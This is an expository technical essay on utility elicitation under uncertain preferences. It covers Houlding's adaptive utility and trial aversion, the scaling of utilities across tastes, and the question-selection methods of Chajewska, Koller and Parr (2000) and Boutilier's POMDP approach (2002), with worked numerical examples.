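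People can also be unsure of their tastes and of the facts at the same time. One of Houlding's examples amounts to a choice between two closed boxes, one holding an apple and the other a banana. Suppose the woman will enjoy only one of the fruits, with utility 1 for that fruit and 0 for the other, and thinks each is equally likely to be the one she enjoys. Looking inside the boxes has no value on its own, because she still would not know which fruit to take. Learning only her taste has no value either, because she would not know which box to open. Learning both raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 1. A myopic method of questioning values each step separately, so it would take neither.

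Facts can be worth more to people who are unsure of their tastes, as an example from Houlding shows. Suppose the woman either gets a utility of 1 from each fruit, or gets 0 from apples and 2 from bananas. If she is certain that she likes them equally, looking in the boxes is worth nothing. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half, looking is worth 0.5.

### Trial aversion

Many people stick to what they know even when trying something new would be worthwhile. *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) introduces the term *trial aversion* for a reluctance to choose options whose utility is very uncertain. It resembles risk aversion, but the uncertainty is about the person's own reaction. For example, a woman who buys a banana knows that she will get a banana, but she may not know how much she will like it.

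Houlding's thesis calls a person *trial averse* towards a reward r if its utility in the average state of mind, u(r | E[θ]), is larger than its average utility, au(r). In his example, a woman chooses between an apple and a banana, and her state of mind θ is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. An apple is always worth 1. If a banana is worth θ − 1, its utility at the average θ of 2 and its average utility are both 1, so she is trial neutral towards it. If it is worth ln(θ/2) + 1, its utility at θ = 2 is still 1, but the three possible values are 0.31, 1 and 1.41, which average 0.90. She is then trial averse towards the banana and buys the apple.

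This definition has a flaw, because it depends on how the theorist numbers the states of mind. Suppose he relabels the same three states 0.31, 1 and 1.41. A banana's utility now equals the label, so its utility in the average state of mind equals its average utility, 0.90. The woman now counts as trial neutral, although her beliefs, utilities and choice of the apple are unchanged. Risk aversion about money does not have this problem, because pounds and dollars are real units that the theorist cannot renumber at will.

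The formula for adaptive utility also does not include a separate dislike of uncertain utility. A banana that may be worth 0.9 or 0.2 counts as much as a fruit known to be worth 0.48. If the woman dislikes trying new things, the utilities themselves must include that dislike.

Houlding finds trial aversion in Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane's study of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. Erdem and Keane estimated that shoppers avoided unfamiliar brands because they disliked not knowing what they would get. A model in which shoppers considered what they would learn from a purchase also fitted the data slightly better than one in which they sought only immediate satisfaction. But these shoppers were unsure how well a detergent cleaned, which Houlding distinguishes from being unsure how much they cared about clean clothes. The study is therefore better evidence that people experiment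 to learn about products than to learn about their own tastes.

### Averaging across different tastes

Every calculation so far has averaged utilities across different possible tastes, which assumes that the possible utility functions are measured on a common scale. But doubling all the values of a utility function, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change the preferences it describes.

Suppose a person has to choose between A and B. With probability 0.6 her true utilities are 1 for A and 0 for B, and with probability 0.4 they are 0 for A and 1 for B. The averages are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so she should choose A. Doubling the second pair of utilities, so that B is worth 2, doesn't change her possible preferences or their probabilities. But it raises the average for B to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so she should now choose B.

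The reversal comes only from the change of unit. Adding a constant to one of the functions changes the averages of A and B by the same amount, so the choice stays the same. The unit also affects the value of information. Learning her true taste would raise her expected utility by 0.4 before the doubling (from 0.6 to 1) and by 0.6 after it (from 0.8 to 1.4). If asking about her taste lowered her utility by 0.5, the system would ask only after the doubling, even though the choice of unit is arbitrary.

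An observer cannot learn the right unit from her choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) studies people who value keeping their options open. Such a person acts as if she had beliefs about what her future preferences might be, and the set of possible preferences is essentially unique. But an average multiplies the probability of each taste by the scale of its utilities, and only the product affects what she chooses, so an observer cannot tell an unlikely but intense taste from a likely but mild one. In the example, doubling the second function has the same effect on the choice as raising its probability from 0.4 to 4/7.

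In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) asked when such averages make sense. According to Houlding, his answer is a condition called *extremum equivalence*. All the possible utility functions must have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and they must assign the same values to these outcomes, such as 1 for the best and 0 for the worst.

Suppose a patient considers full recovery the best outcome and death the worst, whatever her other tastes. Survival with a disability has utility 0.8 under a taste with probability 0.6, and utility 0.3 under a taste with probability 0.4. In a standard gamble, she would find the disability as good as an 80% chance of recovery under the first taste and a 30% chance under the second. Boutilier treats the problem as a two-stage gamble, first over tastes and then over outcomes. The overall chance of recovery is 0.6 ×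 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, which is also the expected expected utility. The average now has a meaning as a chance of recovery, which the patient can compare with the chance that another treatment offers.

The argument still depends on stipulating that the gap between recovery and death matters equally to her under both tastes. Any shared scale from 0 to 1 requires a stipulation of this kind.

Houlding objects that extremum equivalence is unreasonable for many decisions. If a woman is unsure whether she prefers apples or bananas, for example, the best fruit is not the same under both possible tastes. This problem is easy to avoid because the best and worst outcomes need not be among her options. She can still rank her favourite dinner above both fruits and going hungry below both. Shared extremes are harder to find when her possible tastes differ on everything that matters to her, such as whether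 to have children.

Houlding's own method does not require states of mind to share the same best and worst rewards. The person considers pairs of a reward and a state of mind, then assigns 1 to the best pair and 0 to the worst. For each state of mind, the person then compares its best and worst rewards with gambles between those two pairs.

He illustrates the method with a patient choosing between treatments. Each treatment has a score t for speed of recovery and a score s for mildness of side effects, both from 0 to 1. In state of mind θ₁ only speed matters to her, so her utility is t. In state θ₂ she cares about both equally, and her utility before scaling is 0.5s + 0.5t. She judges that the best result in θ₂ would be as good as a 70% chance of the best pair of all, and the worst result in θ₂ as good as a 20% chance. The utilities in θ₂ must therefore run from 0.2 to 0.7, which makes the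 scaled function 0.5 × (0.5s + 0.5t) + 0.2. (Houlding prints 0.4 and 0.3 in place of 0.5 and 0.2, but those numbers do not fit the patient's judgements.)

This scaling can change the decision. Suppose the patient thinks the two states of mind are equally likely. A fast treatment with severe side effects has t = 0.8 and s = 0, and a gentle one has t = 0.5 and s = 1. Without scaling, the fast treatment averages 0.60 and the gentle one 0.625. With scaling, the fast treatment still averages 0.60, but the gentle one falls to about 0.54. The scaled function gives less weight to the state of mind in which side effects matter, because the patient judged that she would have less at stake in that state.

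To make that judgement, she had to compare a result under one set of tastes with a gamble that might give her a different set. Because people cannot choose their tastes, no one can offer her such a gamble, and she can never test her answer by acting on it. Houlding acknowledges that the comparison is far from easy, and that if a person could rank every pair of reward and taste directly, much of the reason for the theory would disappear. His method needs only two comparisons for each state of mind, but an error in either changes the weight of a whole set of tastes.

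### Tastes that change

In adaptive utility, θ never changes. The woman either likes bananas or does not, and only her beliefs about it change. The first banana is informative because her taste is fixed. If her taste instead changed at random every day, with the same probabilities each time, she would learn nothing about tomorrow's banana from eating today's. Over three lunches, trying a banana once and then eating apples would be worth 0.48 + 1.20 = 1.68, so she should eat apples at all three for 1.80.

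Cyert and DeGroot thought their theory could explain fads. New products often have no real advantage over old ones, and in their view people buy them and later drop them as they revise their beliefs about what they like. Houlding thinks it more likely that the tastes themselves change. His explanation better fits fashions that return, because a person learning a fixed taste should switch less and less as her experience grows.

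The thesis reviews several theories of *evolving utility*, in which preferences actually change. In D. J. White's theory, a person's objectives have weights that may shift between decisions. White considers an optimistic case in which the weights shift to maximize her utility, a pessimistic case in which they shift to minimize it, and a case in which they shift at random. In Richard Meyer's theory, outside events change preferences according to known probabilities. AI researchers returned to models of changing preferences in the 2020s.

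Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, considered committees that plan over decades. He noted that Americans judged energy policy differently in 1973 than in 1953 because they had come to care more about the environment. He thought that most planners follow a procedure he called *assumed permanence*, in which the committee makes a new plan at each meeting as if its current preferences will never change. The committee doesn't need to forecast how its preferences will change, but it can make early commitments that are hard to reverse. A committee that expects to change its mind may reasonably choose a plan that looks slightly worse today but is easier to alter.

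It is less clear what such a committee should maximise. Witsenhausen recognised that adding up its utilities at different dates runs into the scaling problem, because the unit and zero are arbitrary at each date. He suggested a *hindsight criterion*, which judges the whole plan by the committee's final preferences. This makes sense if the committee gradually discovers the right thing to do, an assumption Witsenhausen called optimistic. Under that assumption, a change of preferences would be learning of Cyert and DeGroot's kind.

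Cyert and DeGroot also attributed the *Allais paradox*, named after the economist Maurice Allais, to treating utilities as fixed. The choices between 3,000 and 4,000 Israeli pounds that Kahneman and Tversky recorded are a version of it. Houlding objects that adaptive utility can explain the paradox only if people learn their tastes merely by being offered a choice. A person whose beliefs about θ are the same for both questions has a single average utility function, and no single function fits both answers. To give both answers, she would have to learn something about her taste for money between the questions, even though she has received no money.

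He makes a similar objection to their example of a homeowner who is offered her asking price and then no longer wants to sell at that price. The offer may suggest that the house would fetch more, but that is information about the market, not her tastes. If preferences are constructed, an offer or a question could change what she wants, but then she would have no fixed θ to learn.

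## Choosing questions by their value: adaptive elicitation in 2000

In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr, computer scientists at Stanford University, presented a program that makes recommendations without measuring a patient's whole utility function. They considered it virtually impossible to find anyone's exact utilities, so the program keeps a probability distribution over the patient's utilities and asks only the questions that could most improve its recommendation.

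The two-treatment example works the same way, but it has only one unknown utility and two options. Prenatal testing has dozens of unknown utilities, and each option is a plan that covers several decisions, such as having an early test and ending the pregnancy if the result is positive. Decision analysts call such a plan a *strategy*.

### Many utility functions, few good strategies

Earlier work on prenatal testing gave reason to expect that short interviews could be enough. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, a 1998 conference paper that appeared online in 2013, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013) took the utility functions of 55 pregnant women and calculated which of 18 strategies would be best for each woman at various ages. Only four of the 18 were ever best, so two women could have very different utilities and still need the same strategy. The simplest of the four,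 having no test, suited women who were relatively untroubled by the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, and another suited women who feared that outcome most.

The 1998 paper measured a bad recommendation by its *utility loss*. If u is the woman's utility function, π* is the best strategy for it and π is the strategy she receives, then

loss = EU(π*, u) − EU(π, u)

In the two-treatment example, a patient who values the intermediate outcome at 0.9 loses 0.3 by receiving treatment B, which is worth 0.6. The 1998 program grouped the women so that one strategy was nearly best for everyone in a group. It then built a tree of yes-or-no questions to place a new patient in a group. The trees needed at most six questions for teenagers and five for 45-year-olds, whereas a full interview covered 22 outcomes.

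The program chose its questions by information gain, or how well the answers sorted the women in its database into groups. It had no estimate of how much a particular patient might lose by following her group's strategy. The 2000 method chooses questions by their value to the decision and estimates the expected loss before it stops asking.

### A prior learned from other patients

Both calculations require a prior. Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, which dates from 2000 but was published online later, showed how to learn one from a database of other people's utilities. They assumed that the population consists of a few types of people and that the utilities within each type follow a *multivariate Gaussian*, which gives each utility a bell curve and specifies how the utilities vary together. The whole population then follows a *mixture of Gaussians*. The data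 don't show which type each woman belongs to, so the program alternates between estimating each woman's probable type and re-estimating each type's distribution until the estimates settle.

The model also allows for errors in what people say, so it can adjust an unusual answer towards the population average. Suppose utilities for some outcome average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and stated utilities contain errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a woman states 0.9, the best estimate of her true utility is 0.82. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.70. This adjustment helps if she misstated her utility, but misrepresents her if she meant what she said. Chajewska and Koller therefore suggest asking extra questions when someone's utilities look very unusual.

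Their data came from Miriam Kuppermann, a health researcher in San Francisco, who had interviewed 70 women at a prenatal diagnosis centre, 51 of whom completed the interview. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so valuing 22 outcomes by one method took over two hours. The prior leaves out the 19 women who did not finish, who might have benefited most from a shorter interview.

The models that fitted best had three types of women, and each type combined the attributes of an outcome in a different way. Chajewska and Koller took this as support for their idea that such subpopulations exist. Their tests on artificial data weaken that conclusion. When they generated data from two known types and used samples of 10 to 100 people, the program always found one type in which all the attributes interacted and one in which none did, whatever the true structures were. It needed 1,000 to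 5,000 people to recover the true structures or come close to them. With 51 women, it might therefore have found different structures even if all of them combined the attributes in the same way. Chajewska and Koller acknowledge that the database was too small to establish the true structure.

### From one question to the next

Given a prior, the program repeats four steps:

1. It replaces each unknown utility with its mean under the current belief and finds the strategy with the highest expected utility.
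2. It estimates the expected loss from recommending that strategy. If the estimate is below a threshold set in advance, it makes the recommendation and stops.
3. Otherwise, it asks the patient the yes-or-no standard gamble with the highest value of information.
4. It updates its belief on the answer and returns to the first step.

In the second step, the program draws a utility function at random from its belief, finds the best strategy for that function, and calculates how much worse its current recommendation would be. It averages this difference over many draws to estimate the expected loss.

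This expected loss is also the value of learning the patient's whole utility function, so no question or series of questions can be worth more. In the two-treatment example, it is 0.08 before the question about 0.6 and zero afterwards. A program with a threshold of 0.05 would ask the question, while one with a threshold of 0.10 would prescribe treatment B immediately. The threshold is the largest acceptable expected loss, and the program doesn't need to assign a value to the patient's time.

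The average loss can be acceptable even when a minority of patients lose a lot. Suppose that 95% of patients value the intermediate outcome at 0.3 and the other 5% value it at 0.9. Treatment B is best on average, and the expected loss from giving it to everyone is only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. With a threshold of 0.02, the program would prescribe B without asking any questions, and one patient in twenty would lose 0.3. It would fail these patients in the same way as a universal utility function, although a single question would have identified them.

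The third step values each question as if it were the last, a limitation that Boutilier addressed in 2002.

### Why the best thresholds are ties

In the third step, the program has infinitely many possible questions to choose from, because a standard gamble can use any probability from 0 to 1. Chajewska and colleagues showed that the program can ignore nearly all of them.

Suppose first that knowing the patient's utility for one outcome gives no information about her utilities for the others. The program can then plot each strategy's expected utility against the utility of that one outcome, holding the other utilities at their means. Each plot is a straight line whose slope is the probability that the strategy leads to the outcome. In the two-treatment example, the line for A rises from 0 to 1 and the line for B is flat at 0.6, so they cross where the outcome's utility is 0.6.

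If the program asks about 0.5 instead, patients with utilities between 0.5 and 0.6 say yes and receive A, although B would be better for them. They make up a tenth of the prior and lose 0.05 each on average, so the overall loss is 0.005. This loss is why the question about 0.5 is worth only 0.075, while the question about 0.6 is worth 0.08. Moving the threshold to the crossing gives these patients B and doesn't change anyone else's treatment.

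The same argument applies to any threshold. If we take the best strategy after a no and the best strategy after a yes, and move the threshold to the point where their lines cross, everyone is on the side whose strategy suits her better. The program may then find a better strategy for one of the two groups, which can only increase the value of the question.

If k strategies are each best for some value of the outcome's utility, the program has to check at most 2k − 1 thresholds. The number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the size of the decision tree, which lays out every choice and chance event, but k is never larger than the number of points in the tree.

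### Learning about outcomes the program never mentions

Utilities for different outcomes are usually related. A woman who strongly fears having a child with Down's syndrome after a misleading test result will probably also fear it after having no test. A multivariate Gaussian can represent this relationship. Suppose the two utilities each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the correlation between them is 0.8. For every 0.1 increase in one, the expected value of the other rises by 0.08. Because this relationship is linear, the lines for the strategies stay straight and the argument about ties still holds.

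A mixture of Gaussians allows one answer to change the estimates of many utilities at once. Suppose patients are split evenly between two types, and 90% of the first type and 10% of the second would say yes to a certain question. A patient who says yes then has a 0.9 probability of belonging to the first type. The program moves all its estimates of her utilities towards that type's averages, including estimates for outcomes it has never asked her about.

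These calculations need an approximation. Once the program has learned that a utility is above 0.6, it cuts off the part of the bell curve below 0.6, and what remains is no longer Gaussian. The program replaces this belief with a similar Gaussian when choosing the next question, but uses the exact belief to estimate the expected loss. The approximation may therefore lead it to ask a poorer question, but does not distort the estimate it uses to decide when to stop.

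### Fifty-one stored patients

Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on utility functions from the 51 women who had completed Kuppermann's interview. They divided the women into five groups and simulated interviews with each group in turn, using a prior learned from the other four. They ran the test separately for each maternal age because the risk of Down's syndrome rises with age, and assumed that the women's utilities would be the same at every age.

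The model distinguished 108 outcomes. The ranges in the table show how the averages varied with maternal age.

| | Looser threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest questions | 2 | 3 |
| Most questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The saving is large, although smaller than the figure of 108 outcomes implies, because the interview that the program would replace covered only 22. Each of those 22 outcomes needed its own series of gambles, whereas the program usually asked fewer than ten questions in all. With the looser threshold, the program's average loss was similar to that of the 1998 method, and with the tighter threshold it was much lower.

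The losses may be larger than they look. The 1998 study of Kuppermann's data assigned a utility of 1 to the best outcome, a healthy baby after a healthy and fully informed pregnancy, and 0 to the woman's death. If the 2000 experiment used the same scale, a loss of 0.28 is as bad as exchanging the best outcome for a gamble with a 28% chance of death, and even an average loss of 0.02 is equivalent to a 2% chance. Few women would accept such a risk to avoid half a dozen questions, so the tighter threshold seems more reasonable, though it may still be too loose.

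This comparison accepts the utilities as given. It also relies on the same stipulation about scaling as adaptive utility did, because Chajewska and colleagues set the woman's death at 0, presuming that it is "equally abysmal for everyone".

The program's estimate of the expected loss was usually higher than the actual average, and the two converged as it asked more questions. Chajewska and colleagues concluded that the method is "safe" because it does not stop too early. The result supports this for the average patient, but with the looser threshold at least one woman lost 0.28, so the program stopped too early for her.

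### If the answers are wrong

The program simulated answers instead of asking patients. For each question, it looked up the woman's stored utility and took the answer to be yes if the utility was above the threshold. The experiment therefore measures how many accurate answers the method needs, but not whether patients would give accurate answers.

The method has little protection against a wrong answer. After each answer, the program rules out every utility function that conflicts with it, so a wrong answer permanently excludes the true one. Suppose a patient values the intermediate outcome at 0.7 but mistakenly says no when asked about 0.6. The program then treats her utility as below 0.6 and calculates an expected loss of zero. It prescribes B, and she loses 0.1.

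If one answer in ten were wrong at random, asking this question would give an average result of 0.654 instead of 0.68. That is still better than the 0.60 from prescribing B immediately, and the question would be worth asking until almost a third of answers were wrong. But the true expected loss after the answer would be 0.026, so a program with a threshold of 0.02 should continue. This one would stop because it calculates the loss as zero. Chajewska and Koller allowed for errors when they learned a prior from the database, but the 2000 program did not allow for errors in the new patient's answers.

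Chajewska and colleagues argued that their questions should be easy to answer correctly, because the program's thresholds were usually some distance from the patient's point of indifference. The distance averaged 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second, 0.13 for the third, and 0.21 over 20 questions.

A distance of 0.41 gives good protection against a careless mistake, but by the third question the distance is much smaller. Lenert and colleagues had found that changing only the search procedure moved average utilities by 0.10 to 0.15, a shift that could reverse a typical answer to the third question. The program's sequence of questions is also a search procedure, since it moves between outcomes in an order that depends on the patient's earlier answers. The experiment could not show how this would affect her answers, because the stored utilities were fixed.

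Chajewska and colleagues also expected a shorter interview to reduce mistakes caused by fatigue. Practitioners had told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions. If so, asking an alert patient three questions might lead to a better decision than a two-hour interview. This seems plausible, but only an experiment with real patients could confirm it. The argument is also weaker for the patients who need 16 questions.

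The program could take difficulty into account when choosing what to ask. Chajewska and colleagues proposed giving a larger penalty to questions near the point of indifference and a smaller one to a second question in a row about the same outcome, because the patient already has that outcome in mind. The 1998 program already had a simpler safeguard, which was to avoid thresholds where the stored utilities on either side were very close. This made it favour asking the patient to compare two outcomes directly.

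### Preferences that depend on experience

The 2000 program assumes that a patient's utilities stay the same during and after the interview. Chajewska and colleagues suggested that later models could let utilities depend on the patient's circumstances. Practitioners had noticed, for example, that women who personally knew a child with Down's syndrome tended to rate having such a child as less desirable. By contrast, Chajewska and Koller cite evidence that people who have lived through an outcome themselves tend to give it a higher utility than those who only imagine it.

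Chajewska and colleagues also suggested modelling the probability that a patient's preferences will change over time, which they called "more philosophically controversial". Such a model could predict the change using data from earlier patients, but this would not settle which preferences the program should follow. Suppose a patient now values life with a disability at 0.5 but would probably value it at 0.8 after living with it, and that treatment B is better by her present preferences but treatment A is better by her later ones. Someone has to decide which value to use before the program can calculate a best strategy.

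## Elicitation as a planning problem: the POMDP formulation of 2002

Myopic questioning was already a common shortcut in medical software. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, explain that designers of expert systems relied on it because the exact value of a test depends on every sequence of tests that might follow and is intractable to compute. In 2002 Boutilier showed that the shortcut can lead a system to ask nothing when it should ask several questions. He proposed planning the whole interview as a POMDP, so that the value of a question includes the value of later questions, and accepted that the plan would be approximate.

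### The equations

The hidden state is the user's utility function u, which is fixed and assigns a number to each outcome. Each question has a cost c. A decision d ends the process and yields its expected utility, EU(d, u), so the total reward is EU(d, u) minus the cost of the questions.

Let P be the system's belief and V(P) the most it can expect to earn from that point on. Let Qᵢ(l, P) be the value of asking whether outcome i has a utility of at least l and then continuing in the best way. These values satisfy a pair of *Bellman equations*, which define the value of acting now in terms of the value of acting later:

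V(P) = max { EU(d, P) for every decision d, Qᵢ(l, P) for every question }

Qᵢ(l, P) = −c + γ · [Pr(yes) · V(P_yes) + Pr(no) · V(P_no)]

P_yes and P_no are the beliefs after each answer. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number up to 1, reduces the value of whatever comes later. Boutilier's formula adds c, so a cost of 0.05 must be entered as −0.05.

In the two-treatment example, with c = 0.05 and no discounting, the second equation gives the question about 0.6 a net value of −0.05 + 0.68 = 0.63, the same as before.

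Discounting can change whether the system asks a question. With γ = 0.95, which Boutilier used in one of his experiments, the same question is worth 0.95 × 0.68 − 0.05 = 0.596, so the system prescribes B without asking. The discount removes 5% of the treatment's whole value, including the part the patient would have received anyway. This makes sense for a robot that collects rewards over a long period. In an interview that lasts a few minutes, it acts as a second penalty on each question, and the penalty grows with the value of the decision.

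### Answers with a fixed error rate

Chajewska and colleagues' program treated every answer as true. Boutilier allows for mistakes with two fixed error rates, one for users who say yes when their utility is below the threshold and one for users who say no when it is at or above it.

Suppose both error rates are 10% in the two-treatment example. The patient says yes with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, and one yes in seven comes from a patient who should have said no. After a yes, the mean of u is about 0.73 instead of 0.8. The errors reduce the question's value from 0.08 to 0.054.

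A wrong answer no longer rules out the truth permanently, so the system can check an answer by repeating the question. After a yes, asking again is worth about 0.02, because a no would change the system's choice back to treatment B. After a no, asking again is worth nothing, because a yes would only return the belief to its starting point, where B was already the better choice. But this calculation treats errors in the two answers as independent. A patient who misunderstood the gamble will probably misunderstand it again, and the system would then count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

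If people's errors are independent and occur at the 3% error rates in Boutilier's experiments, they should give the same answer to a repeated question 94% of the time. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had 155 people choose between pairs of small money gambles four times. The choices matched in 80.7% of comparisons, which corresponds to an error rate of about 11%. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, participants repeated a choice close to their point of indifference, and only 70.8% chose the same way again, which corresponds to an error rate of about 18%.

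The error rate also varies with the question. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that people contradicted themselves about 5% of the time when one option was better in nearly every respect, and more than four times as often in the hardest comparisons. A 3% error rate would produce contradictions about 6% of the time, so it fits only the easy questions. In *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) call an error rate that does not depend on the features of the choice "inadequate in most circumstances".

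The harm from wrong answers depends on which patients give them. Suppose that patients within 0.1 of the threshold answer at random and everyone else answers correctly. One answer in ten is still wrong, but these errors do little harm, and the question is worth 0.075. A system that assumed a uniform 10% error rate would value the question at 0.054 and ask it too rarely.

Despite these faults, assuming a fixed error rate is more realistic than assuming no errors, as some researchers still do. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), for example, assumes a single true utility function and error-free answers.

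### Seven outcomes and no single question worth asking

Boutilier illustrates the trouble with myopic questioning using an invented problem with seven outcomes. The first six can be arranged in a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes and dislikes the other four, and the system considers each of the six neighbouring pairs equally likely to be the loved one. A loved outcome has a utility between 0.9 and 1, with a mean of 0.95, and a disliked one has a utility between 0 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.05. The seventh outcome is a safe alternative with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8 and a mean of 0.75.

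The system can choose the safe outcome for certain, or it can choose one of six gambles, each of which gives an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes. A gamble on the loved pair is worth 0.95. A gamble that includes only one of the loved outcomes is worth 0.5, and one that includes neither is worth 0.05. Any given gamble matches the loved pair in one case out of six, overlaps with it in two and misses it in three. Before any questions, its expected expected utility is therefore

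(0.95 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.05) / 6 = 0.35

The safe option, at 0.75, is much better.

Suppose the system asks whether outcome 6 has a utility of at least 0.5. A yes, which has probability one third, leaves two possible pairs, 5 and 6 or 6 and 1. A gamble on either pair would then be worth only (0.95 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.725. A no leaves four possible pairs and no gamble worth more than 0.5. The system would choose the safe option after either answer, so the question has no value. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because even a yes to a threshold just below 1 would bring the gamble's value close to 0.75 but never above it. By symmetry, asking about any other outcome in the ring is no better, and a question about the safe outcome cannot change the decision either.

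Further questions do help. After a yes, asking about outcome 5 identifies the pair. After a no, asking about outcome 4 narrows the four remaining pairs to two, and asking about outcome 3 then identifies the right one. The table gives the expected utility when the system makes the best use of a fixed number of questions, before subtracting their cost.

| Questions allowed | Expected utility | Added by the last question |
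|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | – |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The full plan takes two questions with probability one third and three with probability two thirds, or 2.67 on average. At 0.02 each, they reduce the interview's expected value by 0.053, from 0.95 to 0.897. That is 0.147 more than the value of recommending the safe option immediately.

In *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, Frazier and Powell (2010) identify the same difficulty in the general problem of using a limited information budget to find the best of several alternatives. They report that the marginal value of information is not concave, so a little information may be worth nothing even though more would be worth a lot.

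The gain of 0.147 holds only without answer errors or discounting. If 3% of answers are wrong at random, the same plan gains about 0.10. If the answers are perfect but γ is 0.95, it gains only about 0.03. With both errors and discounting, the plan is worth 0.74, and the system should recommend the safe option instead.

Boutilier reports that the myopic approach asks no questions in this problem. That is true of a system that asks a question only when its value exceeds its cost, but the program that Chajewska and colleagues published uses the expected loss to decide when to stop, and here that loss is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. The program would continue, but it would have no basis for choosing a question because every question has zero value.

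If the myopic method happened to ask about outcome 6, at least one question would always have a positive value from then on, and the method would identify the pair after 2.83 questions on average, compared with 2.67 under the best plan. Almost all the harm from myopia in this example comes from failing to ask the first question.

A system that chose questions by information gain would not have that difficulty, but it might ask the wrong question first. Asking whether the safe outcome is worth at least 0.75 splits the belief in half and yields one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. The useful question about outcome 6 yields only 0.92 bits.

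### Why an exact plan is out of reach

Kaelbling and colleagues use *policy trees* to describe an exact method for POMDPs with a finite number of states. Each tree specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. A tree has a value in each state, and its expected value is the average of these values, weighted by the probabilities in the belief. With two states, plotting this expected value against the probability of one of them gives a straight line. Every tree has its own line, and V is the height of the highest line at each point. V is shaped like a bowl because it is low in the middle, where the system is unsure of the state, and tends to be higher towards the edges, where the system can choose an action that suits the state.

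The number of trees grows extremely fast. In *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Hauskrecht (2000) reports that each extra step can turn N lines into A × N^O, where A is the number of actions and O the number of possible observations. With ten actions and yes-or-no observations, 10 lines become 1,000 after one more step, 10 million after two and 10¹⁵ after three. Many of these lines are never the highest, but finding all the ones that matter is intractable. Hauskrecht also reports that if the process has no fixed end, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

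Elicitation adds infinitely many states and questions to the planning problem. Some special cases are easier. White and Holloway (2003) studied one in which the decision maker knows what each alternative will lead to but not how to weigh its attributes. They found a way to plan the questions so that the expected future cost has a finite description, which a computer could in principle calculate. Boutilier settled for an approximation in order to handle general utility functions.

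### Splitting the belief into pieces

When answers may be wrong, an answer changes the weights within a belief without ruling anything out. After a yes in the two-treatment example with 10% errors, the uniform belief becomes a mixture of two uniform pieces. The piece from 0.6 to 1 has six sevenths of the weight and the piece from 0 to 0.6 has one seventh. In the same way, an answer turns a bell curve into two truncated bell curves. (In his written formula for this step, Boutilier accidentally swaps the rates of correct and false yeses.)

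These truncated pieces represent the new belief exactly, whereas Chajewska and colleagues replaced it with a similar Gaussian. But each answer can double the number of pieces, so ten answers can turn one piece into 1,024. The system therefore has to drop pieces with very little weight, or occasionally fit a simpler mixture to the whole belief.

Boutilier estimates the value of each question only for beliefs with a single component. For a mixture, the system takes the weighted average of the question's values for the components. This average is exact for decisions, because expected utility is linear in the belief, but it gives only an upper bound on the value of a question. Boutilier's proof that it is exact for questions too assumes that the value function V is linear. V is convex, so its value at a mixture is at most the weighted average of its values at the components, and can be much lower.

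This limit can be misleading, as the seven-outcome problem shows. Each possible pair is one piece of the belief, and within a piece the best gamble is known. Without discounting, any question therefore has a value of 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 in every piece and on average, even a pointless question about the safe outcome, although the best plan is worth only 0.897. The averaging rule in effect treats the right pair as something that will be revealed without any questions, so it gives the same value to questions that would reveal the pair and questions that would not.

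### Estimating the value of a question

Boutilier approximates the value of a question with a quadratic function of the threshold and the bounds of the piece. There is a good reason for this choice. When the belief is uniform and the system will decide after one question, the true value is quadratic in the threshold over the range where the answer matters. In the two-treatment example with perfect answers, the value of asking about a threshold l above 0.2, before subtracting the cost, is

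0.6 · l + (1 − l²) / 2

This curve peaks at 0.68 when l = 0.6. When l is below 0.2, the answer cannot change the decision, so the value stays at 0.60. A single quadratic cannot fit both the flat part and the hump. The true curve becomes more complicated when more questions may follow.

The flat part also hinders the search for the best threshold, because a search that began at 0.1 would have no slope to follow. Boutilier states that the true curve is concave, so that a method that always moves uphill should find its peak, but the curve in this example is not concave.

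The computer learns the quadratics before any user arrives. It picks a belief and a question, calculates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from its current estimates, and adjusts the estimate for that question towards the result. It starts with one-question interviews, whose values it can calculate exactly, and then moves on to longer ones. The finished estimates are meant to work for any starting belief built from suitable components, so a clinic could change its prior without repeating the training. Boutilier concedes that Chajewska and colleagues' program could easily have looked several questions ahead too, but would have had to do these calculations during the interview.

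### Experiments without users

Boutilier ran his experiments in simulation, with no users, on an ordinary desktop computer. In the smallest problem, four of the six decisions each led to a different outcome with probability 0.7 and to each of the other outcomes with probability 0.1. Each question carried a penalty of 0.08. The first 64,000 training updates, which covered interviews of one question, took 83 seconds. Updates for longer interviews took much more time, mainly because the computer had to search for the best next threshold. The table gives the times for these longer updates, the last two of which are calculated from the average time per update.

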